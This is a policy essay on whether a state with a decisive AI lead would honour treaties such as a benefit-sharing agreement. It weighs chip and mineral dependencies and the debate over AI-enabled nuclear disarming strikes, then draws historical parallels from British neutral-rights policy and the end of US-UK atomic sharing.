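The pessimistic view and the view based on legitimacy differ first over how much a leading state would still need its partners, which depends partly on what AI could replace. Even a great power relies on other countries for chips, minerals, customers, researchers and military bases, and its safety depends on its rivals not using their nuclear weapons. Some of these dependencies would probably last many years longer than others.

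### What a leading state gets from other countries

Chips are the most awkward dependency, because AI runs on them. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. Much of the memory these chips use comes from South Korea. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the mirrors in those machines come from Germany. A leading state that lost these suppliers' cooperation could lose its lead.

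To end this dependency, AI would have to help the leader build its own factories and machines much faster than people do now. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. The leader could rely on its existing chips for a while. But the research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. At this rate, a country that received no new chips for 18 months would have about a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have.

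The United States produces more energy than it uses, while China imports roughly 70 percent of its oil. But China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in motors and missiles. When China restricted exports during a trade dispute in 2025, Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week. AI could reduce this dependency by finding cheaper refining methods or magnets that need no rare earths, but it could not give a country mineral deposits it lacks, and someone would still have to build the plants.

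A country exports mainly to pay for its imports, so the leader would need foreign customers less as its own factories replaced foreign goods. For that to happen, AI would have to run physical production, which requires capable robots as well as software. The United States starts closer to self-sufficiency than China, since exports equal about 11 percent of its economy, compared with about 20 percent of China's. But the leader might need foreign customers more for a time, because AI companies sell their services worldwide and need the revenue to buy more chips.

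A state with a decisive AI lead may lose its need for skilled foreigners first, because AI only has to do their work to replace them. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and 37 percent in the United States. But in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the American developer Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

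Allies also provide territory. The United States watches for missiles with radars in Britain and Greenland, and shares a satellite ground station with Australia at Pine Gap. AI could replace such sites only by making satellites and long-range drones cheap enough to do the same work from orbit or from home. Forces run by AI might need foreign ports and airfields more than today's forces. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that an enemy would concentrate on destroying any system that gave the other side a large advantage, so the leader would have to replace its equipment constantly.

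A better model would not immediately end these dependencies. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to adopt them often matters more than who invents them.

### The case that AI could bring a decisive advantage

Even a self-sufficient state would have to fear nuclear retaliation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two degrees of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals with better drones or with cyberweapons that wreck their infrastructure, but its rivals could still answer an extreme threat with nuclear weapons. If the state had a "strategic monopoly", its rivals would be unable to retaliate even with nuclear weapons.

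The path to such a monopoly begins with AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system working together, each 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, the leader would make a decade's progress in a year. A rival seven months behind would then be behind by what used to be almost six years of progress. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of months could plausibly be decisive for this reason.

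Delaney suggests that the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage by outgrowing the rest of the world economically, inventing new weapons, or destroying its rivals' ability to strike back. In Senate testimony in 2025, Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND gave the example of a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to respond with its own cyberattack.

The economic path may not require AI that improves itself. According to RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a leader could also extend its lead by using data from its systems to build better ones, or by spending its profits on more infrastructure. In the report's simulations, rivals caught up when technology spread easily or the leader could not expand quickly. But when these feedback effects were strong enough, even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance.

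*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent argument about nuclear weapons. A successful disarming strike would have to destroy the rival's silos, submarines and mobile launchers before they could fire, and missile defences would have to stop whatever was left. Pimpale thinks expense has done more than physics to prevent such a strike, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth.

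His example is missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence is hopeless. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the leader can afford to build more interceptors than its rival can build missiles. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold one Pimpale forecasts would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

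Even a tenfold cost reduction would be hard to achieve by automating office work. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, production made up 31 to 51 percent of spending, and research and administration made up the rest. If AI eliminated all research and administration costs, production costs would still have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent for total spending to reach a tenth of its original level. Pimpale replies that much of the production cost is also intellectual work. For instance, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

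### Why a disarming strike is so hard

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent. An attacker can destroy all the weapons, stop the order to launch them, or shoot down the missiles.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale suggests adding radar satellites that detect a submarine's wake, lasers that can detect objects perhaps 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow any submarine that is found. The defender could respond by playing recordings of submarines into the sea or by keeping its submarines near home. It could also use AI itself, and the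 Modern War Institute suggests underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature.

AI is good at finding patterns in satellite images, so mobile missile launchers on land look easier to find. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that cheap measures, such as netting over roads, decoys and faster trucks, would make the search much harder. A lagging state could take all of these measures without advanced AI.

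The attacker also has to find everything at once. If a rival has 100 hidden submarines and launchers, and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent each, the chance that at least one survives is still nearly one in ten, and a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Real failures would not be independent, since one flaw in the tracking software could make the attacker miss the whole fleet.

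Cutting off the order to launch might not prevent nuclear retaliation. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

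Missile defence has to track warheads that travel at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and hit them, all within about half an hour. Winter-Levy says a system the United States is considering might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's.

Nobody could rehearse such an attack against the real targets, so a president would have to trust that an AI system had found every weapon. James Fearon considers this a basic limit on any AI, however intelligent. He argues that a disarming strike is a unique event with a vast number of parts that could fail, and that more computing power cannot supply the missing information about how they would behave. Defenders can add to the uncertainty by hiding weapons in randomly chosen places. Fearon's chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage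 and colleagues (2025), which Mitre and others edited for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

Fearon also argues that a perfect missile shield would not end the danger, because a rival could smuggle nuclear bombs into the leading state's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, though he doubts nuclear war would then be among the five worst problems.

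Weisiger applies similar reasoning to ordinary war. Competent enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. A new military AI would probably also have blind spots that a motivated enemy could exploit. Winning battles also does not guarantee political control. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

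These arguments make a decisive strategic advantage look unlikely unless AI produces a technology nobody has foreseen. They do much less to rule out subnuclear dominance, at least over countries without nuclear weapons.

### A lead measured in months

Pimpale's argument assumes that the leader's costs fall while its rival's stay the same, but the United States and China are currently much closer than that. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In December 2026 the best openly released Chinese models were still some months behind. The leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparisons of public models may understate the gap.

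A lead of a few months matters more as AI progress speeds up. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of task a model can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. Public models had gone from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that doubling rate, the models of a country seven months behind could handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

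AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely in large part because AI was helping with the research. This is well short of the tenfold speed-up Hendrycks and colleagues described. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent. Two newer models did better but had already been exposed to the method.

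A seven-month lead would probably be too short to build the systems that Pimpale describes. The United States plans to launch the first of its new radar satellites in 2028, and a network that could watch the oceans would take longer. If the project took five years, a rival seven months behind would have equally good design tools for almost four and a half of those years. Its costs would also have fallen, and it could spend the savings on decoys and quieter submarines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a country with today's systems, but not over one only slightly behind.

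A state with a short lead would also lose more than it gained from most treaty breaches, because other countries would remember them after the lead had ended. In the earlier example of a temporary lead, even an impatient state gained from breaking its agreement only if the lead lasted more than four years. The Modern War Institute adds that a decisive lead in finding hidden weapons might be both brief and hard to recognise at the time, so a government could miss its chance or act on a lead it did not have.

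A lead of months could still benefit the leader if it used that time to stop its rival from catching up, for instance by sabotaging the rival's data centres. The leader might also be able to run more systems than its rival even after losing its advantage in quality. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on both the quality and the number of a country's AI systems. A country with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips could do only about a tenth of the work.

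### Whether the state commands the lead

Companies own the leading American models, and a government can use their lead to escape its treaties only if it can direct those companies. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power, though a private company in London developed it.

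The events of June 2026 are stronger evidence. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government did this without a licensing law, and the executive order it had issued in June described its testing arrangements as voluntary.

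The American government can therefore stop a company from offering a model, but it may not be able to make an unwilling company build what it wants. Anthropic has fought the Pentagon in court in a dispute that began over military uses of Claude. Taking over a company might not solve the problem either, because researchers can resign. As long as AI development depends on researchers, the leading state also needs their consent, though they might object to autonomous weapons but not to breaking a trade agreement.

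### What would still hold at each level

A state with a modest lead is some months ahead but still needs foreign chips, minerals and allies, as the United States does now. A state with a large lead is years ahead and can make most of what it used to import, but its rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with an overwhelming lead has a decisive strategic advantage. The table shows how each lead would affect the state's reasons for complying with treaties.

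| Reason to comply | Modest lead | Large lead | Overwhelming lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinciding interest | Remains | Remains where the treaty still suits the leader | Remains where the treaty still suits the leader |
| Reciprocity | Strong | Weak in trade, strong in nuclear arms control | Gone |
| Retaliation | Strong | Protects nuclear rivals' vital interests and little else | Gone |
| Reputation | Strong | Matters for whatever the leader still needs | Matters only if the leader expects to need others again |
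| Legitimacy | Strong | Depends on how much the leader values willing help | Weak abroad, still useful at home |
| Domestic law and officials | Remains | Weaker if AI agents have replaced officials | Depends on who controls the AI systems |
| Internalized norms | Remain | Remain for old rules | Remain only while the leaders share them |

An AI lead would free a state from some kinds of dependence before others. The state might stop needing foreign researchers while still buying every advanced chip from Taiwan, and would then have good reason to treat its chip suppliers better than its other partners.

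The dispute over decisive strategic advantage matters most for pledges not to attack or coerce other nuclear powers. If Fearon and the other sceptics are right, those powers could still deter a state with a large lead from breaking such pledges, but they could not enforce the sharing treaty in the same way. Winter-Levy observes that contests between nuclear powers tend to be won by the side that cares more and will run the greater risk. China could credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but hardly to collect a debt of 5,000 units. The United States could therefore safely default on the treaty long before it could disarm China.

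## What Britain did with neutral rights when it ruled the seas

No state has yet had a large AI lead, so evidence about how one might behave has to come from states that were once far ahead in something else. Britain had the world's strongest navy for most of the period between the 1750s and the First World War, and it argued throughout about rules that limited what a navy could do. How much it needed other countries varied from war to war. If the pessimistic view is right, Britain should have respected the rules most when it depended most on the countries those rules protected.

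### What a neutral ship could carry

A neutral state takes no part in a war. Its merchants usually want to trade with both sides, and each side wants to stop them from supplying the other. Britain long allowed its warships to stop neutral ships, search them and take any enemy property on board. A prize court then decided whether the capture was lawful. Neutrals preferred the rule of "free ships, free goods," under which a neutral flag protected an enemy's cargo.

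Even that rule did not protect contraband, meaning goods useful in war. Lawyers came to distinguish two kinds. A navy could seize absolute contraband, such as guns, if it was going to any enemy territory. It could seize conditional contraband, such as food, only if it was going to the enemy's government or armed forces. Grinberg's *Trade in War* (2025), a study of commerce between enemies, points out that a government could cancel most neutral rights by declaring everything contraband.

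In a blockade, warships close a stretch of enemy coast to all shipping. Neutrals objected to "paper blockades," which a government proclaimed without sending enough ships to enforce them. Under the doctrine of continuous voyage, a court could treat a cargo's trip from New York to Rotterdam and then on to Germany as one voyage, so the navy could seize the cargo before it reached Rotterdam.

### The Rule of 1756

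In 1674 England promised the Dutch "free ships, free goods", meaning that it would not seize enemy goods from Dutch ships unless they were contraband. Keeping the promise became a disadvantage during the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), when the British navy cut France off from its Caribbean colonies. France had reserved trade with those colonies for its own ships, but it now opened the trade to neutrals, and Dutch merchants took part.

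*Commerce on Trial* (Helfman 2011) describes how Britain escaped the promise without formally ending the treaty. After failing to renegotiate it, British officials argued that the treaty did not cover trade with French colonies, because those ports had been closed to the Dutch in 1674. The prize courts developed the Rule of 1756, a general principle that a neutral could not take up in wartime a trade closed to it in peacetime. They also began to use the doctrine of continuous voyage against French goods that passed through neutral ports.

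Britain's own needs limited how hard it pressed the Dutch. In 1759 its ambassador in The Hague, Joseph Yorke, threatened to treat the Dutch as enemies if they shipped Swedish cannon to France. When a ship carrying cannon reached Amsterdam, he watched it closely but took no public action. He explained to London that Britain was also buying weapons in the Netherlands and might lose those supplies.

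Naval supremacy sometimes made Britain more lenient toward neutral traders. In February 1759 a prize court condemned the cargo of a Dutch ship, the *Novum Aratrum*, because its owners had not shown which goods came from French colonies. By July 1760 the appeal judges had returned everything. Helfman argues that Britain could by then be conciliatory because it had captured Guadeloupe and all but crushed the French navy. In terms of the earlier model, supremacy had reduced both what Britain could gain by breaking the rule and what it would lose.

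### Neutrals with navies

In 1780 Russia organised the League of Armed Neutrality, whose members threatened to defend their merchant ships by force. The Royal Navy outnumbered their combined fleets, but Britain was already fighting France, Spain and its American colonies, so it mostly left the League's ships alone to avoid provoking Russia as well. The Dutch were weaker, and Britain declared war on them that December, as they were about to join the League. It cited other grievances, including a secret draft treaty between Amsterdam and the American rebels.

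Russia, Sweden, Denmark and Prussia formed a second league in 1800. A British fleet attacked the Danes at Copenhagen the following April, with Horatio Nelson leading the assault. Tsar Paul of Russia had just been murdered, and his successor soon agreed that Britain could take enemy goods from neutral ships. Even after winning by force, Nelson claimed that the law was on his side. A document published by the US State Department quotes him telling the House of Lords that "free ships, free goods" was a proposition "so monstrous, so contrary to the law of nations."

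American merchants had found a way around the Rule of 1756. They brought sugar from French and Spanish colonies to the United States, paid duty on it and shipped it on to Europe as American goods. British judges had generally accepted this, but in 1805 they ruled in the case of the *Essex* that a trip with a stop in an American port might still count as a single voyage from the colony to Europe. Seizures of American ships then rose sharply.

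The Orders in Council of 1807 went much further. These were decrees that the monarch issued on the advice of ministers, without a new act of Parliament. Napoleon had declared Britain under blockade in 1806, although he had no fleet that could enforce it. Britain retaliated by declaring a blockade of every port that kept British ships out, and required neutral ships bound for those ports to stop in Britain first and usually pay duties. It also sold thousands of licences to trade with the enemy. It would have had no reason to do that if it had only wanted to punish Napoleon, so profit was clearly part of the purpose.

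The United States responded by restricting trade with Britain. British manufacturers lost sales and campaigned against the Orders, and in June 1812 the government announced that it would suspend them. Congress declared war two days later, before the news could cross the Atlantic. Britain needed its American customers enough to change course, but took more than four years to do so. The peace treaty of 1814 did not mention neutral rights.

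### Why the strongest navy accepted limits

During the Crimean War, Britain and France agreed not to take enemy goods from neutral ships unless they were contraband. Seven powers made this permanent in the Declaration of Paris, or *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, of April 1856. It had four rules:

- Privateering is abolished. Privateers were private ships that a government licensed to capture enemy vessels.
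- A neutral flag protects enemy goods, except contraband.
- An enemy flag does not expose neutral goods to capture, except contraband.
- A blockade is binding only if enough ships enforce it to really prevent access to the enemy's coast.

Britain thus gave up a right it had defended for a century. Lemnitzer's *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013) argues that the Declaration was a package deal in which Britain accepted wider neutral rights to get rid of privateering. The main target was the United States, which had a small navy but a huge merchant fleet that it could quickly turn into raiders. Hattendorf (2015), reviewing Lemnitzer's book *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*, finds this persuasive. The American government also saw the danger and offered to give up privateering only if every navy stopped capturing merchant ships altogether. It never joined the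 Declaration.

Grinberg adds two other British interests. The rule on blockades made it harder for smaller navies to blockade Britain. Britain was also a trading nation that expected to be neutral in many future wars. Gabriela Frei, another historian of the period, similarly argues that Britain used maritime law as an instrument of foreign policy between 1856 and 1914.

In all these accounts, the strongest state may accept legal limits for its own benefit, as Ikenberry argues the winners of great wars do. The accounts also make the Declaration look shallower, in the sense used by Downs and colleagues, because Britain had good reasons of its own to do much of what the Declaration required. It no longer had those reasons in 1914, when it was at war with a major trading power surrounded by neutral ports.

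### Paying for the *Alabama*

Britain was neutral in the American Civil War. In 1862 a shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederacy. The American minister in London warned the British government, but it acted too slowly to stop the ship from leaving. The *Alabama* then captured more than 60 Union merchant ships.

After the war the United States demanded compensation for the damage done by this and other British-built raiders. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, the two countries agreed to have five arbitrators decide whether Britain had used "due diligence" to keep such ships from leaving. Britain stated in the treaty that it did not think this rule had been law in 1862, but agreed to let the arbitrators apply it. In 1872 the arbitrators awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold, about 4 percent of the British government's yearly revenue. The British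 arbitrator dissented, but Britain paid in full the next year.

Britain's compliance is impressive, since some later great powers have refused to accept rulings that cost them no money, but Britain also had a strong interest in the rule. It owned the world's largest merchant fleet, which a future enemy could attack with raiders ordered from neutral American shipyards. The danger seemed especially real in late 1870, when Russia renounced the Black Sea terms and raised the prospect of another war. Britain also had to defend Canada, which shared a long border with the United States, and the United States had just shown it could raise an enormous army. By paying the award, Britain gained better relations with the United States and a rule that would protect British ships.

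The case still helps in judging the sharing treaty because it shows that a leading state can pay a large sum when a tribunal orders it to. But Britain's payment was a small fraction of its revenue, and the United States could do Britain serious harm. Neither condition is likely to hold when the obligations under the sharing treaty fall due.

### The London Declaration

The Declaration of Paris did not define contraband. Britain promised to respect neutral rights in the Boer War, which began in 1899, but after a series of defeats it started seizing neutral cargoes as contraband. According to Grinberg, it stopped when Germany and the United States threatened retaliation, and it compensated the German owners.

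Ten naval powers tried to settle the question at a conference in London. Their declaration of 1909 listed absolute contraband, conditional contraband and goods that no state could treat as contraband. Article 35 protected conditional contraband, which included food, on its way to a neutral port, even if it was likely to continue to the enemy. The doctrine of continuous voyage would therefore no longer apply to food.

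British critics thought the government had given away too much in the London Declaration, and in 1911 the House of Lords rejected a bill needed to carry it out. No signatory ratified the declaration. Britain therefore entered the First World War with no treaty duty to follow it, although the signatories had stated that its rules broadly matched existing international law. Britain was still bound by the Declaration of Paris.

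### Adopting a treaty in order to change it

On 20 August 1914, about two weeks after entering the war, Britain adopted the London Declaration by an Order in Council "as if the same had been ratified," subject to some changes. The stated reason, in The London Gazette (1914), was that Britain, France and Russia wanted their navies to treat neutrals alike. The full text, in The New Zealand Gazette's *Order in Council in relation to Declaration of London* (1914), shows that Britain replaced the contraband lists with its own and set aside Article 35, so its navy could now stop food on the way to Rotterdam if there was evidence that the German army would get it.

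A second order, on 29 October, excluded all the declaration's lists, including the list of goods that were supposed to be always free. The table compares some of the 1909 categories with the new British lists in The London Gazette (1914).

| Goods | London Declaration, 1909 | British lists, October 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber | Always free | Absolute contraband |
| Iron and nickel ore | Always free | Absolute contraband |
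| Raw hides | Always free | Conditional contraband |
| Aircraft | Conditional contraband | Absolute contraband |
| Food | Conditional contraband | Conditional contraband |
| Raw cotton | Always free | Not listed until August 1915 |

The October order was more lenient in one way, since it put conditional contraband bound for a neutral port at risk of seizure mainly when the papers named no buyer or named one in enemy territory. But in those cases the owner had to prove that the cargo was innocent.

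Food was still only conditional contraband, and the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online notes that in the autumn of 1914 the British government expressly did not intend to starve German civilians. In February 1915, Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in which its submarines would sink merchant ships. Britain answered on 11 March with an order to stop all goods from reaching or leaving Germany. The text in The London Gazette (1915) claims an "unquestionable right of retaliation."

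This order contradicted the Declaration of Paris because it let the navy take ordinary German goods from neutral ships. It also applied to ships sailing to and from neutral ports. Ministers avoided the word "blockade" in the order because a lawful blockade had to be effective, and Sweden could still trade with Germany across the Baltic. Retaliation was also a weak justification, because much of the harm fell on neutrals who had broken no law. Germany had defended its own submarine zone as retaliation for earlier British measures, including Britain's declaration in November 1914 that the whole North Sea was a military area.

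The government tried to reduce the harm to neutrals. It promised not to endanger their ships or crews, and the prize court could return goods that weren't contraband or hold the money from their sale until peace was made. Ministers knew that similar orders had helped bring about a war with the United States in 1812.

British judges also resisted some of the changes. In April 1916 the country's highest prize court ruled in the *Zamora* case that the government could not rewrite international law by issuing an Order in Council. Koh's theory predicts this kind of internal restraint. But the judges added that they would enforce genuine reprisals unless these were unreasonably hard on neutrals, and they later upheld the order of March 1915.

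On 7 July 1916 Britain dropped the London Declaration altogether. The order in The London Gazette (1916) explains that the many amendments to the declaration might have raised doubts about whether Britain meant to act "in strict accordance with the law of nations," as it said it had always intended to do. Britain thus presented dropping the declaration as proof that it respected the law.

### Why Britain kept arguing about law

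The American historian Isabel Hull thinks such language was more than a disguise. *A Scrap of Paper* (2014), her book on international law in the First World War, compares how the main belligerents made decisions. Reviewing it in the London Review of Books in 2015, Susan Pedersen quotes Hull's conclusion that "Britain took law enormously seriously, even when it was breaking it." British ministers and clerks debated the blockade in legal terms and asked independent lawyers for advice beforehand. German commanders usually decided first and had lawyers defend the decision later. Germany also came to argue that new weapons and conditions had cancelled the old rules.

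By a conservative estimate, the blockade killed some 300,000 civilians, and Hull does not claim that law made it humane. Pedersen also objects that Britain may have found law easier to respect because Britain was strong. Existing rules suited a state with a large surface fleet better than one that relied on submarines. Hull partly accepts this, and observes that a powerful state has time to change rules gradually and get other states to accept the changes.

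Britain's power also let it hurt neutrals without breaking a rule. In a letter responding to the review, Nick Howard points out that Britain had a near monopoly on international telegraphs, marine insurance and steam coal for merchant ships. A British company could lawfully refuse coal to a Dutch captain who would not submit to inspection. A state with a large AI lead could similarly refuse to supply chips or computing power to governments that opposed it, unless a treaty obliged it to sell them.

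### Whether needing America made Britain gentler

The United States was the most powerful neutral, and Britain bought food, cotton and munitions there throughout the war. Britain's early conduct fits the dependence hypothesis well. The softer rule of October 1914 followed American protests. Cotton was used to make explosives, but Britain kept it off the contraband list until August 1915 because the American South relied on selling it. When Britain added cotton to the list, it secretly arranged to buy enough to support the price. In February 1915 a former German ship, the *Dacia*, set out for Europe with American cotton under an American flag. The British let the French navy seize it, at the American ambassador's suggestion, because Americans were less likely to resent France.

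The following year is much harder to explain by dependence. In July 1916 Britain blacklisted more than 80 American firms and individuals accused of helping its enemies, and it dropped the London Declaration the same month. Yet Britain was becoming more dependent on the United States. By October it was spending about £5 million a day on the war and had to find about £2 million of that in North America. The chancellor, Reginald McKenna, warned that by the following June the American president would be able to dictate terms. If dependence alone determined compliance, British measures should have become milder.

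One reason they didn't is that the American government made little use of its power. In *The End of Neutrality*, Coogan (1981) argues that President Wilson's policies favoured Britain so much that the United States gave up its legal status as a neutral early in the war. Grinberg thinks American pressure was enough to restrain both Britain and Germany for a time. The cotton episode supports her, but Wilson's failure to act on his protests against the 1915 order supports Coogan. American business also had reasons not to press Britain too hard. Exports to the Allies rose from about $825 million in 1914 to $3.2 billion in 1916, so cutting Britain off would have hurt the United States as well.

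Another reason is that Britain had more to gain from tightening its controls as the war went on. Before 1914 a government committee planned for a short war, in which cutting off Germany's raw materials would not have had time to take effect. Grinberg shows that Britain restricted its own trade with the enemy more tightly as it came to expect a longer war. At first it licensed British firms to import German dyes they could not get elsewhere, and it did not end all trade with the enemy until October 1918. Expecting a longer war probably also made Britain less willing to let neutrals supply Germany.

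In February 1917, after the United States had broken off relations with Germany, Britain tightened the rules again. Under a new order, Britain presumed that a ship sailing to or from a neutral country bordering enemy territory was trading with the enemy unless it first called at an Allied port. The American consul general reported the order in a telegram, *The Consul General at London (Skinner) to the Secretary of State*.

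The United States entered the war in April 1917 and stopped defending neutral rights. It soon restricted its own exports to the neutrals around Germany, and Grinberg writes that the belligerents then abandoned those rights for the rest of the war. In March 1918 the British and American governments took over more than 100 Dutch merchant ships in their ports. Even then they cited a legal basis, the old right of angary, which lets a state at war use neutral property if it pays for it.

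By this time Britain needed the United States more than ever, because American government loans were paying for much of its war effort. But the United States wanted a tighter blockade. Dependence on other states therefore supports a treaty only if those states want it kept and are willing to use their power to that end. A state with an AI lead that still needed Taiwan's chips would have reason to consider Taiwan's wishes, but that would help China collect its 5,000 units only if Taiwan pressed the leading state on China's behalf.

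### How Britain differed from a state with an AI lead

Britain never came close to self-sufficiency. It imported more than half its food, and by 1914 Germany had a powerful fleet and the United States had a larger economy. Britain's behaviour is therefore better evidence of how a state would act with a modest AI lead, or with a large lead in only one kind of power, than with a decisive strategic advantage.

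Britain also expected to be neutral in later wars while the current neutrals fought. Grinberg notes that the Royal Navy had orders to avoid setting precedents that an enemy could use in a later war. A state that expected its lead to be permanent would have less reason for such caution.

Hull describes Britain's record mainly in western Europe, where it dealt with states whose opinion mattered to it. Pedersen asks whether the argument would be as convincing elsewhere, and mentions the famine that Allied requisitions caused in East Africa and the starvation of blockaded populations in the Middle East. These people could do almost nothing to punish Britain for mistreating them, so their position was closer to that of the states a dominant AI power would no longer need.

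Finally, the rules on neutral trade were vague and disputed, so they were easy to stretch. A promise to pay half the gains from AI would also leave the leader room to argue, though it sounds much clearer. The leader could claim that the treaty covered only the kinds of AI that existed when it was signed, as Britain claimed that the Dutch treaty covered only the ports open in 1674. It could also count most of its new wealth as ordinary economic growth, or deduct the cost of every data centre before dividing the rest. China might then receive a few hundred units instead of 5,000, while the leader argued that it legally owed nothing more.

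## What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

Britain had more warships than its rivals, but the United States was the only state with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. The United States had also promised to share the technology with Britain, and it was already ahead when the time came to keep that promise. This makes the wartime atomic agreements the closest historical parallel to the sharing treaty, although the two allies trusted each other far more than the United States and China do.

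### What Roosevelt promised

British scientists showed early in the war that a bomb was feasible, but Britain could not spare the money and factories to build one. It pooled its work with the American project instead. Roosevelt and Churchill set out the main terms in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943):

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.
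- Neither would give information to third parties without the other's consent.
- Scientists working in the same field would share their research fully. For the design and operation of large plants, the two sides would make whatever arrangements helped to finish the bomb quickly.
- The American president would decide how to divide any industrial benefits after the war, and Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the president considered fair.

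The last term let the leading partner decide what it owed. The agreement also did not clearly require the United States to keep sharing after the war. A note of a September 1944 conversation at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park added that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes "should continue after the defeat of Japan" until both sides agreed to end it.

The Quebec Agreement was probably a binding treaty. UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) lists it as a treaty in force from the day of signature, and the State Department later published it in its own treaty series. Churchill told MPs that it was "solemn, formal, and official" (Hansard, 1954), though secrecy had prevented ratification in either country. The Hyde Park note was weaker because it only recorded a conversation and described what "should" happen.

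Very few people knew about either document. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the American officials in charge of the bomb had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park note, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photograph of it in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Roosevelt's copy had apparently been misfiled with naval papers because the project's code name, "Tube Alloys," sounded like ship parts. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947.

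### How the sharing stopped

Britain expected to use the project's findings to build its own plants after the war. In November 1945 Truman signed a short memorandum with the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and Canada's Mackenzie King, stating their desire for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. But American officials had already told the British that they would share no more information until the governments made new arrangements, and by April 1946 the talks had deadlocked.

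One American objection to a new agreement was legal. Arneson's 1953 State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, explains that the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties, so the agreement might have become public while the UN was discussing how to control atomic energy.

Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects and concentrated on radar and jet engines because it expected to receive the results. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from Truman's memoirs, quotes his reply that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged the United States to help build British plants after the war. Truman added that he would not have signed the November memorandum if anyone had told him it was meant to create that obligation. He had a reasonable case on the wording of both documents, but the reply he printed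 did not address the Hyde Park note, which was much harder to reconcile with his position.

Britain also asked Canada to support its interpretation. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (Acheson, 1946) enclosed Canada's reply, which mentioned that Canada had given the Americans full information about its own work. Acheson took this as a way of avoiding the question.

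Congress then outlawed sharing in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which barred any exchange of information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Passing secret data abroad carried penalties that included life imprisonment and, in some cases, death. Only treaties approved by the Senate and international agreements later approved by Congress could override the Act, so the agreements Roosevelt had signed no longer had any force in American law.

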